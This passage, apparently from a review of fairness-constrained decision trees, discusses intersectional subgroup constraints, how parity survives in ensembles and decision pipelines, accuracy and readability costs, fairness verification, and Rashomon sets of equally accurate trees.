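With all four intersectional groups, the correction fails even when leaves can hold numerical values. Three independent constraints on four leaves allow only one solution, which gives every leaf the same value, 0.51. A tree needs more leaves to satisfy these constraints and still distinguish between applicants, but more leaves make it harder to read.

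### Adding constraints only when a group needs them

An integer program for fair classification can in principle include a constraint for every intersectional group, but there may be millions of such groups. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) add these constraints only as needed. The solver starts with none. Whenever it finds a promising classifier, a second integer program searches for a group that this classifier treats too unfairly. If there is one, the solver adds a constraint for that group and continues. It stops when the best classifier treats no group too unfairly.

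The tests used five datasets from the 2018 US census survey for California and the version of subgroup fairness that compares false positive rates. The limit γ was 0.01, except on one dataset, where it was 0.005 because even an unconstrained model met the looser limit. The dataset on public health coverage has 12 sensitive attributes and 56,008,799 possible conjunctions. No run on any dataset needed more than 47 constraints, and accuracy fell only modestly. On new data, violations were mostly below 1.5 times the limit.

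The small number of constraints is not very surprising. Each model was trained on 10,000 people, so most of the 56 million groups were empty. Because of the size weighting, a group can exceed a limit of 0.01 only if it includes more than 100 people with an unfavourable true outcome. Still, the approach was more reliable than GerryFair, the software for the game between Learner and Auditor. GerryFair uses quick approximate methods to search for unfair groups, and the integer program often found groups that were treated more unfairly. An auditor who relied on GerryFair might therefore declare a classifier fair when it isn't.

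The main experiments used linear classifiers, not trees. In a preliminary test with sets of three rules, the solver sometimes failed to find a good model within four hours. Němeček and colleagues write that existing methods for fair trees, including FairOCT and DPF, either ignore intersections or treat each one as a separate group. Treating each one separately is workable for race and sex, where four groups need six pairwise constraints, but ten yes-or-no attributes would need more than 500,000.

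Nobody seems to have published an optimal tree trained with constraints added one at a time, although FairOCT looks suitable because it is already an integer program. Speed would be the obstacle, since FairOCT seldom finishes at depth 3 even with a single fairness criterion. DPF would need a more basic change, because in the worked tree it never considers accepting L4, the leaf that matters most for the intersectional groups. It would have to record three imbalances for each candidate instead of one, so it could discard far fewer candidates.

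### Small groups and the choice of groups

Intersectional groups soon become too small for reliable measurement. With 50 people in a group and a true acceptance rate of 70%, the observed rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. If a bank compared 100 such groups under a perfectly fair tree, the highest and lowest rates would typically be about 30 points apart by chance. Some groups may have no members in the data, and so no rate to compute. Foulds and colleagues deal with this by adding a small constant to each count, which pulls the rates of tiny groups towards one half. Molina and Loiseau found that, with many groups and few people, this constant largely determines the result. They suggest combining only as many attributes as the data allow. For example, a bank with four attributes might measure race and sex together and age and disability together, and add the two results. This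 gave better estimates in their experiments, but it can miss unfairness that appears only when all four attributes are combined.

Weighting unfairness by group size avoids the statistical problem of small groups by giving them very little weight. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of a majority but only 10% of a minority. If the minority is half of the population, the weighted unfairness is 0.175. If it is 1%, the weighted unfairness falls to 0.007, which is within the limit that Němeček and colleagues used, although each member of the minority is treated just as badly. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) reports a stronger criticism, that leaving groups out of a fairness definition for convenience is itself the gerrymandering the definition was meant to prevent. Kearns and colleagues can reply that no sample supports a guarantee for a group it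 barely contains. That is a good reason not to certify fairness for such a group, but it doesn't justify certifying the tree as fair to everyone. A bank that uses the weighted measure should therefore also list the groups that were too small to check.

It is also unclear where to stop dividing people into smaller groups. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, count 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation in a typical survey, or 2,520 combinations. They see no principled stopping point and warn that so many constraints could leave no solution. Giving everyone the same answer always satisfies statistical parity, but it may be the only solution, as in the worked tree.

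The law gives partial guidance. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023) distinguishes two cases. A minimum height for a job disadvantages women and people from countries with a lower average height, and the two disadvantages add up for women from those countries. A court can deal with this by looking at each ground separately. A ban on headscarves, by contrast, specifically affects Muslim women. European Union law lists the protected grounds but has few provisions on combinations, and the European Court of Justice has resisted treating intersectional discrimination as a category of its own. Spanish law has covered it explicitly since 2022. A woman of race A whom the relabelled tree rejects would have trouble showing a disadvantage by race alone or by sex alone, because neither exists.

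Even a complete list of groups would leave the choice of criterion open. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that if two groups differ at all in their features, satisfying any finite list of criteria does not rule out violating another. Their definition of a criterion includes the average of almost any function of the features, so a difference in average income counts as a violation even if the tree never uses income. A bank can't use the theorem to decide which of the remaining differences it should worry about.

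## Does a fair tree stay fair when combined with other decisions?

So far, we have treated the tree's decision as final. In practice, a bank may combine the votes of several trees, require applicants to pass further checks, or compete with lenders that use their own trees. In an invented example, three trees each accept 40% of group A and 40% of group B, so none has a parity gap. All three accept the same people in group A, but their decisions are independent in group B.

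| Combined rule | Group A | Group B | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 40% | 35.2% | 10% to 60% |
| At least one tree accepts | 40% | 78.4% | 40% to 100% |
| All three trees accept | 40% | 6.4% | 0% to 40% |

The figures for group B are 3 · 0.4² · 0.6 + 0.4³, 1 − 0.6³ and 0.4³. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates possible when each tree accepts 40% of a group. The trees cast an average of 1.2 votes for acceptance per person, and a majority requires two, so a majority vote can accept at most 60% of the group. It can accept as few as 10%, if that tenth gets all three votes and everyone else gets one. Three trees with parity could therefore form a forest whose acceptance rates differ by 50 points between groups.

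Parity constrains the share of each group that a tree accepts, but a combined decision also depends on how often the trees accept the same people. That overlap can differ between groups even when every split is neutral, such as when each tree has a single split that sends 40% of each group to its accepting leaf.

### Votes and averages

Averaging is safer than voting in one respect. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the trees' scores, then for each group

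mean of (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3 = (mean of s₁ + mean of s₂ + mean of s₃)/3

whether or not the trees agree about individuals. If every tree has equal mean scores for A and B, so does the forest. Fitzsimons, Al Ali and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Fair Regression*, rely on this to build fair random forests and boosted trees out of regression trees with corrected leaf values. The guarantee ends once the bank applies a cut-off. In the example both groups have a mean score of 0.4, but accepting everyone above 0.5 is the same as a majority vote, and the gap of 4.8 points returns.

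Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, measured the fairness of 168 ensembles, most of them from Kaggle. One averaged the scores of nine models and had a gap of 20.3 points between men and women on German Credit. Removing two boosted-tree models reduced the gap to 14.8 points, although both were fair on their own. Another ensemble combined a decision tree with three other models on the Adult data. The tree's scores were all 0 or 1, so when averaged they often outweighed the other models' more moderate scores. Switching from averaging to an equal-weight vote reduced the gap from 14 points to 7 and accuracy from 83% to 81%. In at least one other ensemble, averaging was fairer. Gohar and colleagues did not constrain any of the models to be fair, so their figures don't show how much parity a forest of fair trees would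 lose.

The closest evidence on why groups fare differently comes from neural networks. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) averaged ten networks at a time on 15 tasks with photographs of faces and medical images. Averaging always improved performance, but it often widened the parity gap, by up to 2.2 points. They attribute this to the networks disagreeing more about one group than about the other, as the trees in the opening example do. Setting a separate threshold for each group on the ensemble's output corrected this well and kept the gain in performance.

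A majority vote preserves a minimum true positive rate more reliably than it preserves equal rates between groups. Suppose each of three trees has a true positive rate of 70% in both groups, meaning it accepts 70% of the people who would repay. If the trees agree completely about group A and err independently about group B, a majority vote accepts 70% of A's repayers and 78.4% of B's. The rates are no longer equal, but neither is lower than under a single tree. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) proves that a vote keeps the minimum true positive rate of its members if, within each group, the ensemble is more often confidently right than confidently wrong. When errors are independent, a rate above 50% for every member is enough. Voting keeps rates equal between groups only to within a bound, because it can help one group more than another.

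Sampling error raises the rate each member must reach in validation. If the validation and test data each include 100 people from the smallest group whose true outcome is favourable, a member needs a validation rate of about 62% to give 95% confidence that its test rate will exceed 50%. Rystrøm and colleagues tested their method on medical images, and trees trained on the same records may make the same errors too often for the 50% rule to apply.

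Adding voters does not necessarily bring a majority vote closer to demographic parity. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, a 2026 paper on combining the judgements of people who label data, proves that as the number of sufficiently skilled voters grows, the vote's demographic parity gap approaches the gap in the true labels. With few voters, the vote can accumulate their biases.

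Drawing one tree at random for each applicant avoids the problem, because a group's acceptance rate is then the average of its rates across the trees. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) uses this method to build a fair ensemble from unfair classifiers whose gaps between groups cancel. In one of its examples, two such classifiers together reach 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for the best single fair classifier. However, an applicant's loan may then depend on the draw.

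When a forest must give a fixed answer, repair methods work on the trees' combined vote. EiFFFeL rechecks the forest's fairness gap as it flips leaves, and *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) calculates each group's acceptance rate from the whole forest.

### Decisions that compete for the same person

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the general theory of such combinations. It deals mainly with an exact form of individual fairness, which requires that, for each task, two people's chances of a favourable decision differ by no more than a set distance between them.

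Their first case is a website with room for one advertisement. An employer and a seller of household goods each decide fairly whom to bid for, and a tie-breaking rule picks the winner if both want the same person. They prove that for any tie-breaking rule, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair in competition. This holds for any two tasks, provided that each has at least one distance other than 0 or 1.

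The proof is short when the seller always wins ties. Take two people, u and v, who are equally qualified for the job but differ as customers. The employer bids for each with probability q, and the seller bids for them with probabilities p_u and p_v. The employer reaches a person only if the seller doesn't bid, so the difference in their chances of seeing the job advertisement is

(1 − p_u) · q − (1 − p_v) · q = q · (p_v − p_u)

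The permitted difference is zero, because u and v are equally qualified. But with q = 80%, p_u = 50% and p_v = 10%, u sees the job advertisement 40% of the time and v sees it 72% of the time. The full proof constructs suitable classifiers for the other tie-breaking rules.

The theorem shows only that such classifiers exist, but Dwork and Ilvento expect the problem to be common. They cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which an advertisement for science and technology careers, intended to be gender-neutral, reached men and women unevenly because some groups' attention was in high demand.

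Their remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, first picks a task at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, and then runs only that task's classifier. If the job is picked half the time, u and v both see its advertisement 40% of the time. The method also preserves group criteria such as statistical parity, and a platform can apply it without changing either classifier. But it leaves more slots empty. In this example, u sees some advertisement 65% of the time instead of 90%, and v 45% instead of 82%.

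### One acceptance or several

An applicant who needs one loan cares whether at least one bank approves it. Dwork and Ilvento study the same situation in university admissions. If two students have chances of 50% and 1% at each college, applying to two colleges raises their chances of getting at least one place to 75% and about 2%. The difference grows from 49 points to 73, even though each college kept the difference within the permitted distance. With very many applications both chances approach 100%, but few students apply to that many colleges. Students who can afford more applications also have an advantage over equally qualified students who can't.

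However, if a set of colleges is fair in combination and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of a place, adding another fair college that also gives everyone at least a 50% chance keeps the combination fair.

Requiring several acceptances can be just as harmful. Suppose a university admits ten equally qualified students and its aid office offers each of them full funding with the same probability. Students with family money can attend without the funding, while those without family money can attend only if they receive it. Both offices treat the ten students alike, but the students' chances of attending are unequal.

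Lenders that use similar models are more likely to reject the same applicants. In the opening example, 60% of group A are rejected by all three trees because the trees agree about them, compared with 21.6% of group B. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) follows the same applicants across several employers and reports the first large-scale evidence that hiring algorithms in use cause this kind of systemic rejection. By contrast, an earlier study sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms and found that about as many applicants were rejected everywhere as would be expected if the firms decided independently.

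*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how widely the objection applies. When firms hire in turn, each taking the best candidate still available, rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, even if they share a ranking. This reply is weaker for lending, because one bank's loan to a strong applicant doesn't move a weaker applicant up the next bank's list.

### Chains of decisions

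A chain of checks keeps statistical parity if each check has parity among the people who reach it, just as a tree does if its splits are neutral. The three trees in the opening example don't meet this condition. Everyone in group A who passes the first tree also passes the second, but only 40% of those in group B do. Auditing the second tree on all applicants would not reveal this difference.

Equal opportunity is harder to preserve. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) considers an employer who interviews some applicants and hires some of those interviewed. If qualified minority applicants are 1 + ε times as likely as their majority counterparts to be interviewed, and 1 + δ times as likely to be hired once interviewed, they are (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as likely to be hired overall. In the paper's example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and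 two jobs. Tripling the minority's relative chance at either stage gives the same expected result, 1.5 majority and 0.5 minority hires.

The multiplication works only if "qualified" means qualified for the job at both stages. Suppose 90% of good workers in the majority have a good CV, but only 50% in the minority do. The employer interviews everyone with a good CV and hires every good worker it meets. Each stage has a true positive rate of 100% for both groups by its own standard, yet the employer hires 90% of the majority's good workers and 50% of the minority's. A later stage can't correct this, because the people screened out never reach it.

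When places are limited, a candidate's chance of selection also depends on who was considered earlier. People with friends at a company hear of a vacancy first, and the company may fill it before others apply, even if it judges each candidate fairly. Dwork and Ilvento propose PermuteThenClassify, which puts all candidates in random order and applies a fair classifier until the places are full. If only as many candidates remain as places, it accepts them all. This preserves individual fairness but not always group parity. In their counterexample, one group has a single member, whom the classifier accepts with probability 75%, and the other has two members, with probabilities of 100% and 50%. Both groups average 75%, but with one place to fill, the method selects the single member of the first group with probability 31% and members of the second group with an average probability of 34%.

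Selection can also determine whom a person competes with later. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe a company that chooses teams fairly and then promotes the best performer in each. If it always pairs minority employees with a more experienced majority colleague, perhaps as a mentor, the minority employees will seldom be promoted. Each step looks fair on its own, but the combined process can be arbitrarily unfair. The paper proposes designing the first step for a family of possible later rules, by giving similar people similar chances of joining each kind of team. The company can then change its promotion rule within that family without redesigning its hiring.

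*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that even a single decision-maker can have no parity gap in any one period and still have a gap close to 100 points over all periods combined. For instance, a bank might accept every applicant in one month, 99 from group A and one from group B, and reject every applicant in the next, one from A and 99 from B. Neither month has a gap, but over both months the bank accepts 99% of applicants from A and 1% from B.

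### Groups that the data do not record

Combining decisions makes the problem of intersecting groups worse, because another decision-maker may single out a group that the first one cannot identify. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of parents. Suppose an employer wants a job advertisement to reach 60% of 100 qualified men and 60% of 100 qualified women, 40 of whom are new mothers. A seller of household goods outbids the employer for all the new mothers, so the advertisement reaches only 36 women, which is 60% of the other 60. The employer notices the gap and bids more for women until the advertisement reaches all 60 who are not new mothers. It now reaches men and women at the same rate, but no new mothers see it, while new fathers still see it as often as other men.

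Subgroup fairness would catch this if parenthood were a recorded attribute. But employers often don't have that information, and the law may forbid them to collect it. The seller has an ordinary commercial reason to use it.

### What a tree's designer can check

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of single components can't establish whether a system is fair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise calls for analysing the whole system, including the people and procedures around the model. A designer with data only on the tree can still learn something about how it will combine with other decisions.

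The mix of groups in each leaf shows which later rules could make acceptance rates unequal. After the bank flips L3, the worked tree accepts 70% of each group, but 57% of the accepted members of B come from L3, compared with 14% of those of A. If a loan officer later rejects half of each group's applicants in L3 as too risky, the acceptance rates fall to 65% for A and 50% for B. If all the tree's splits were neutral, a later rule that depends only on the leaf could not create such a gap.

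Another decision-maker's acceptance rates give a rough bound on the gap between groups after both decisions. Suppose a loan needs approval from both the tree and a credit insurer, and each would approve 70% of applicants in each group. Then between 40% and 70% of a group can pass both tests, so the combined gap is at most 30 percentage points. Narrowing the bound requires records of both decisions for the same applicants.

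Such records are often unavailable. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes seven stages between an employer's vacancy and the list of candidates the employer receives. Analysts choose search keywords without documenting them, a platform ranks candidates by rules that the agency can't inspect, and no feedback loop would reveal discrimination after the handover. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explores how to monitor fairness across the stages of hiring when organisations are reluctant to share data. It uses multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their records. A group of lenders could in principle measure their combined parity gap this way, if they all took part and could match their applicants.

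## How fairness constraints affect accuracy and readability

The parity limit lowers the worked tree's accuracy from 73% to 68%. Keeping the tree small may also reduce accuracy, because a forest or a neural network under the same limit might make fewer errors. Jo and colleagues measured this additional loss and called it the price of interpretability.

### The price of a small tree

The researchers used FairOCT, their exact method, to train trees of depths 1 to 3. They limited the gap between groups in acceptance rates, true positive rates, false positive rates, or both true and false positive rates, and varied the limit from 1 to 55 percentage points in one-point steps. The datasets were COMPAS (6,172 people in four racial groups), Adult (30,162 people, grouped by sex) and German Credit (1,000 people, divided at age 25). They split each dataset five times into 75% training data and 25% test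 data.

The competitors included the 2010 method and the 2019 penalty model, which produce only trees, and three methods that work with almost any model:

- Correlation removal changes the features before training, so that they no longer vary with the sensitive attribute on average.
- A grid search trains the model with 100 different weightings of the penalties for unfairness.
- Randomised thresholds, the correction that Hardt and colleagues proposed, change the decisions after training.

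Jo and colleagues combined each of these three with ordinary trees, logistic regression, random forests, neural networks, and two methods that compare a new case with stored ones (k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines).

At the same fairness gap on test data, the best complex model was on average 4.2 points more accurate than FairOCT. On German Credit, a random forest with correlation removal beat FairOCT's depth-2 trees by 6 points. On COMPAS, a neural network beat them by about 3 points, but it had no results to compare for gaps below 15 points. The average covers only gaps that both kinds of model reached, so it leaves out most of the strictest limits. FairOCT's gaps on COMPAS ranged from 0 to 30 points, a range no other method matched. On the other two datasets, no other method consistently achieved gaps below 5 points.

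Near-complete parity is less impressive than it sounds, because FairOCT's least accurate trees on COMPAS were only about as accurate as a constant prediction. Some competing methods also did suspiciously badly. Randomised thresholds, which are designed to remove gaps, left gaps of 60 to 90 points, which may reflect the set-up more than the method.

The 4.2-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of size, because FairOCT's long running times also limited its training data. On Adult, it learned from 2,700 people, while the complex models could use about 22,600. A faster exact method might narrow the gap, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with one.

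### Counting parameters

Jo and colleagues introduced decision complexity to compare the readability of different kinds of models. They define it as the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction for a new case. They count all the nodes in a tree, the coefficients in a regression, the connections in a neural network, and the stored cases in methods that compare new cases with stored ones.

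| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree, depth 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Full tree, depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
| Neural network | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Support vector machine | 3,255 | 10,542 | 454 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 4,629 | 22,621 | 750 |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

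By this measure, the neural network is simpler than the ordinary tree on both COMPAS and Adult. But when Jo and colleagues separately rate how easily a person could work through each model, they give the tree "medium" and the network "low". The measure favors the network because it counts every node of the tree, although each prediction follows only one path. In a balanced tree with 779 nodes, that path has about nine questions. The network uses all 700 connections for every prediction, so the definition, taken literally, would make the tree much simpler.

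The count also doesn't reflect what the parameters mean. Flipping L3 leaves the worked tree at seven nodes but makes that leaf harder to justify. Correlation removal doesn't add nodes either. With two groups, it shifts each group's incomes until the averages match, so a test such as "income above $40,000" then applies to an adjusted figure instead of the person's actual income. Ferry and colleagues describe a study of recidivism prediction which found that fairness methods often transform features in ways people can't interpret.

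Parameter counts don't measure how well people understand a model, and the ratings of how easily someone could follow each model are the researchers' own judgement. Nobody seems to have published a user study that tests whether people understand a fairness-constrained tree as well as an ordinary one. The closest is the study in *FairSight* (2019), where participants used a visual tool to make fair decisions with the German Credit data and rated how understandable and useful it was. But that study tested the tool's charts and measures, not trees.

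An experiment to test whether fair trees remain readable would not be hard to design. Loan officers could receive an ordinary tree and a fair tree of the same size, predict each tree's decision for a few applicants, and say what an accepting leaf implies about repayment. They could also try to work out which group each tree favours. Until someone runs such an experiment, claims that fair trees remain readable are based on the trees' size.

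### What a reader sees in a fair tree

The worked tree shows how a constraint can make a tree larger. Before the bank flips L3, it can prune the tree to its root test without changing any decision. Afterwards, it must keep the lower right test, so the pruned tree has five nodes instead of three. Someone who sees only "accept" at L3 will also assume that most applicants there repay. Printing the repayment rate beside each decision would prevent this, but it would show every applicant in L4 that the bank had accepted people in L3 who were likely to default.

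Fair trees are not always larger. In the Fair-C4.5 experiments, GRXFR's tree for Adult had about a quarter fewer nodes than the ordinary one. Ferry and colleagues also report that fairness constraints can reduce overfitting and so produce sparser models. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021), by Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and selects trees, to improve both accuracy and individual fairness. The resulting models were on average 35% to 45% fairer than conventionally trained tree ensembles and orders of magnitude smaller. Much of the size difference may come from comparing trees with ensembles, so the comparison doesn't show that fairness itself makes a tree smaller.

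Fairness constraints can also change which feature is at the root, as when FAHT replaced capital gains with age. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) shows why the root feature may not be the main reason for a tree's decisions. Suppose a bank accepts only people who have both a stable job and a high income. A tree that tests the job first makes exactly the same decisions as one that tests income first. If income is related to race, a tree with income at the root may therefore be no less fair than one that has it further down.

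Some methods use more than one tree. With Stempel's two-tree method, the reader has to average two scores. Other methods draw a tree at random, so an applicant has no fixed rule to check.

### Separate thresholds inside the tree

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, aim to keep both the tree and its features readable. They distinguish a readable model structure from readable variables, which decision complexity does not do. Their policy trees recommend an action, in this case a training programme for unemployed people in Switzerland, instead of predicting a label. The sensitive attributes are sex and nationality, and the tree may test age, previous earnings and whether someone has a degree.

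The method has four steps:

1. Replace each person's value, such as their earnings, with its rank within their own group, for example among Swiss women.
2. Find the best tree that splits on these ranks.
3. Translate each threshold back into francs or years, separately for each group.
4. If several people have exactly the threshold value, send the right share of them each way by a random draw.

At the root of the worked tree, this would send the top 45% of each group left, instead of 60% of A and 30% of B. If the original threshold was an income of $40,000, the new one might be $46,000 for A and $35,000 for B. Someone earning $38,000 would go left as a member of B but right as a member of A. Every test is in dollars again, but the reader needs two trees, and the bank must explicitly treat people differently by group.

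The Swiss application has four groups. With a tree of depth 3 for each group, the full set of rules can have 63 nodes, including the tests that identify the group, compared with 15 for a single tree. The random draws complicate the rules further, especially for a yes-or-no feature such as having a degree, because everyone with the same answer is tied.

Bearth and colleagues evaluated the rules by estimated months in work over 31 months. They measured unfairness with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the recommended programme is unrelated to the group and 1 if the association is perfect.

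| Rule | Months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| A computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree that may test sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that may not test them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with adjusted features and estimates, translated back | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Best estimated programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| The same, with estimates adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |

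Fairness improved greatly at almost no cost, but this was an easy case. Sending everyone to a computer course is perfectly fair by this measure and gives only 0.009 months less than the unadjusted tree, about a quarter of a day. The tree had little to lose. (The caseworkers' figure is hard to compare, because only about a quarter of the unemployed people actually entered a programme, while the simulated rules send everyone to one.)

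Readability limited how much fairness the method could achieve. Adjusting only the estimated benefits of each programme keeps one ordinary tree but lowers Cramér's V only from 0.266 to 0.248. The larger reduction requires adjusted features and therefore separate trees. When the researchers counted only employment in the final year, the tree on ranks had a Cramér's V of 0.008, which rose to 0.028 after they translated the tree back into readable thresholds with random draws.

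Some association remains because the method adjusts each feature separately. Earnings ranks have the same distribution in every group overall, but perhaps not among the older people without degrees who reach a particular split. The theorem on neutral splits avoids this problem by requiring neutrality at every node.

Individuals can also see large changes even when the overall average stays the same. Under the fair tree, 577 people were in clusters that did worse than under the tree that ignores sex and nationality, and 595 were in clusters that did better. The most affected clusters lost or gained about two months of work on average. About 90% of people were in clusters with no average change. A reader comparing the two trees can see that the thresholds moved, but not who was worse off as a result.

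### Finding unfairness in a readable tree

Ferry and colleagues list easier auditing as one of the main benefits of readable models. An auditor can easily spot a test on sex or race, but the tree in the worked example contains no such test. To see its 30-point gap, the auditor needs a table of how many members of each group reach each leaf.

Automatic verification can help with models that are too large to check by eye. In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2023), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues look for applicants whose prediction would change if only their sex changed. Their program first finds all regions of feature values where this might happen. It then searches for short conditions that avoid these regions, such as "monthly salary above $4,000", and adds longer ones in later rounds. Anyone who meets one of the conditions provably gets the same prediction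 as an otherwise identical person of the other sex. Testing sample cases can find discrimination but can't provide such a proof.

Calzavara and colleagues applied the method to random forests with up to 13 trees of depth 6. For the largest forests, sex could affect at most 0.6% of predictions on Adult test data, 2% on a health dataset and 37.5% on German Credit. On randomly generated people, these upper limits were 24%, 26% and 49%, so a forest that looks almost fair on ordinary cases may be much less fair on unusual ones. Ten conditions cleared about 90% of eligible people in the Adult and health test data, and 20 cleared about 80% on German Credit. Six rounds took about half an hour for Adult, but the time grows exponentially with the size of the forest. The researchers call the conditions understandable because they are few and short, but again they did not ask any users.

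The worked tree would pass this check for every applicant. It never tests group membership, so changing only an applicant's group can't change the decision. This proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether the tree uses proxies for group membership.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses proxies by changing related features too. One example is a short hiring program that uses only years of experience and college rank, where a lower number is better. It hires anyone from a college ranked 5 or better, and anyone whose experience minus college rank is above −5. The program does not use ethnicity, but in the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to a person's college rank.

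The program hires an applicant with 13 years of experience and a college rank of 16, because experience minus rank is −3. If the same person belonged to the other group, their college rank would be 21 and the difference −8, and the program would reject them. The decision changed in this way for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants.

To find where this happens, Akash and colleagues pair each applicant with their counterpart and label the pair fair or unfair. They then train an ordinary decision tree to predict the label. In the hiring example, the tree produced 97 rules that covered 98% of the unfair cases. The rules can send such cases to a human reviewer or change the decision. Adding the rules to the program reduced the unfair cases from 2,250 to 2. With neural networks, the same approach removed 40% to 70% of discriminatory decisions.

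The example weakens the claim that readable rules reveal unfairness. The hiring program is easy to understand, but describing where it discriminates takes 97 rules. The method worked so well because the simulation specified exactly how ethnicity affects college rank. A bank would have to specify how ethnicity affects income, address and every other proxy, and its audit would be only as reliable as those assumptions.

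Explanations of complex models can be even less reliable. Ferry and colleagues describe "fairwashing", in which a company presents a fair-looking explanation, such as a small tree, for an unfair model. In one user study they cite, misleading explanations increased people's trust in such models. An explanation can also wrongly suggest that a fair model relies on a sensitive attribute. Using a tree to make the decisions avoids both problems, provided outsiders can confirm that it is the one in use.

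Publishing the group counts that an auditor needs can compromise privacy. Ferry and colleagues report that attackers can use information about a model's fairness to reconstruct the sensitive attributes of people in the training data. For instance, if a leaf contained only members of group B, its published counts would reveal the group of any past applicant known to have reached it.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can influence the result, and its strictest form conflicts with guaranteed parity. That form requires any tree the learner might produce from one dataset to be possible from every other dataset, including those on which it would be unfair. The only trees that are fair on every dataset give everyone the same answer. Weaker guarantees, such as approximate fairness with high probability, allow other trees, with some loss of accuracy.

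### Choosing among equally accurate trees

Instead of imposing a limit in advance, a bank could list all the good trees and choose a fair one. The algorithm TreeFARMS, from *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), produces such a list. It scores each tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for every leaf, and keeps all trees that satisfy

score ≤ (1 + ε) · score of the best tree

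where the user chooses the tolerance ε. The bank can then compare the trees on any fairness criterion, or on whether loan officers find them sensible, without training again. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a more efficient way to compute these sets.

A search of this kind may be enough to replace specialised training methods for fairness, stability and robustness. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* examines this possibility. For sparse trees, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), the sets contained individual trees that did as well on these criteria as models optimised for them directly. The study examined each property separately, so a fair tree may not also be stable.

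The tolerance determines whether the list includes a fair tree. With the splits of the worked tree fixed, the most accurate labelling with a smaller gap adds 6 errors, and the most accurate with no gap adds 10. A bank that accepts a loss of two points, or 4 errors, will find no fairer labelling among these. A theorem in the TreeFARMS paper offers one way to judge whether a loss is small. If someone removes k of n cases and finds the best tree for the rest, that tree's score on the full data is at most 2k/n above the best possible. For 5 of the 200 applicants, this bound is 5 points, the same as the accuracy lost by closing the gap. The bound is a worst case, but it suggests that a few different records could matter as much as the fairness limit.

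The size of the tolerance also has legal consequences. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* explains that US disparate impact law proceeds in three steps. A claimant shows that a lender's decisions favour one group, the lender argues that its business requires those decisions, and the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the business as well. If many models are equally accurate, the lender can hardly defend a gap between groups on accuracy alone. Some legal scholars therefore think companies should have to search for fairer models themselves.

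It is uncertain how much a search for fairer models would find among small trees. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* counts every possible list of predictions as a model, which gives 2^N models for N people. It acknowledges that learning algorithms could never produce some of them. It also shows that, with enough data, the average model within the allowed accuracy loss uses all of that allowance, so a bank that allows a loss of one point should expect to lose the full point. Researchers it cites doubt that fairer models found by searching will stay fair on new data.

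Long lists of trees can also exaggerate how much choice there is. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* examined the sets for COMPAS and three other datasets and found many trees that look different but have identical decision logic. Still, the remaining differences can affect many people. In one experiment in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a set of more than two million trees disagreed about 52% of the cases. A case counts as a disagreement if even one tree gives a different answer, so nearly all the trees may have given the same answer in most of these cases. But a rejected applicant might be able to point to an equally accurate tree that would have accepted them. Even if the bank shows them the threshold they missed, they can reasonably ask why it chose the tree with that threshold.
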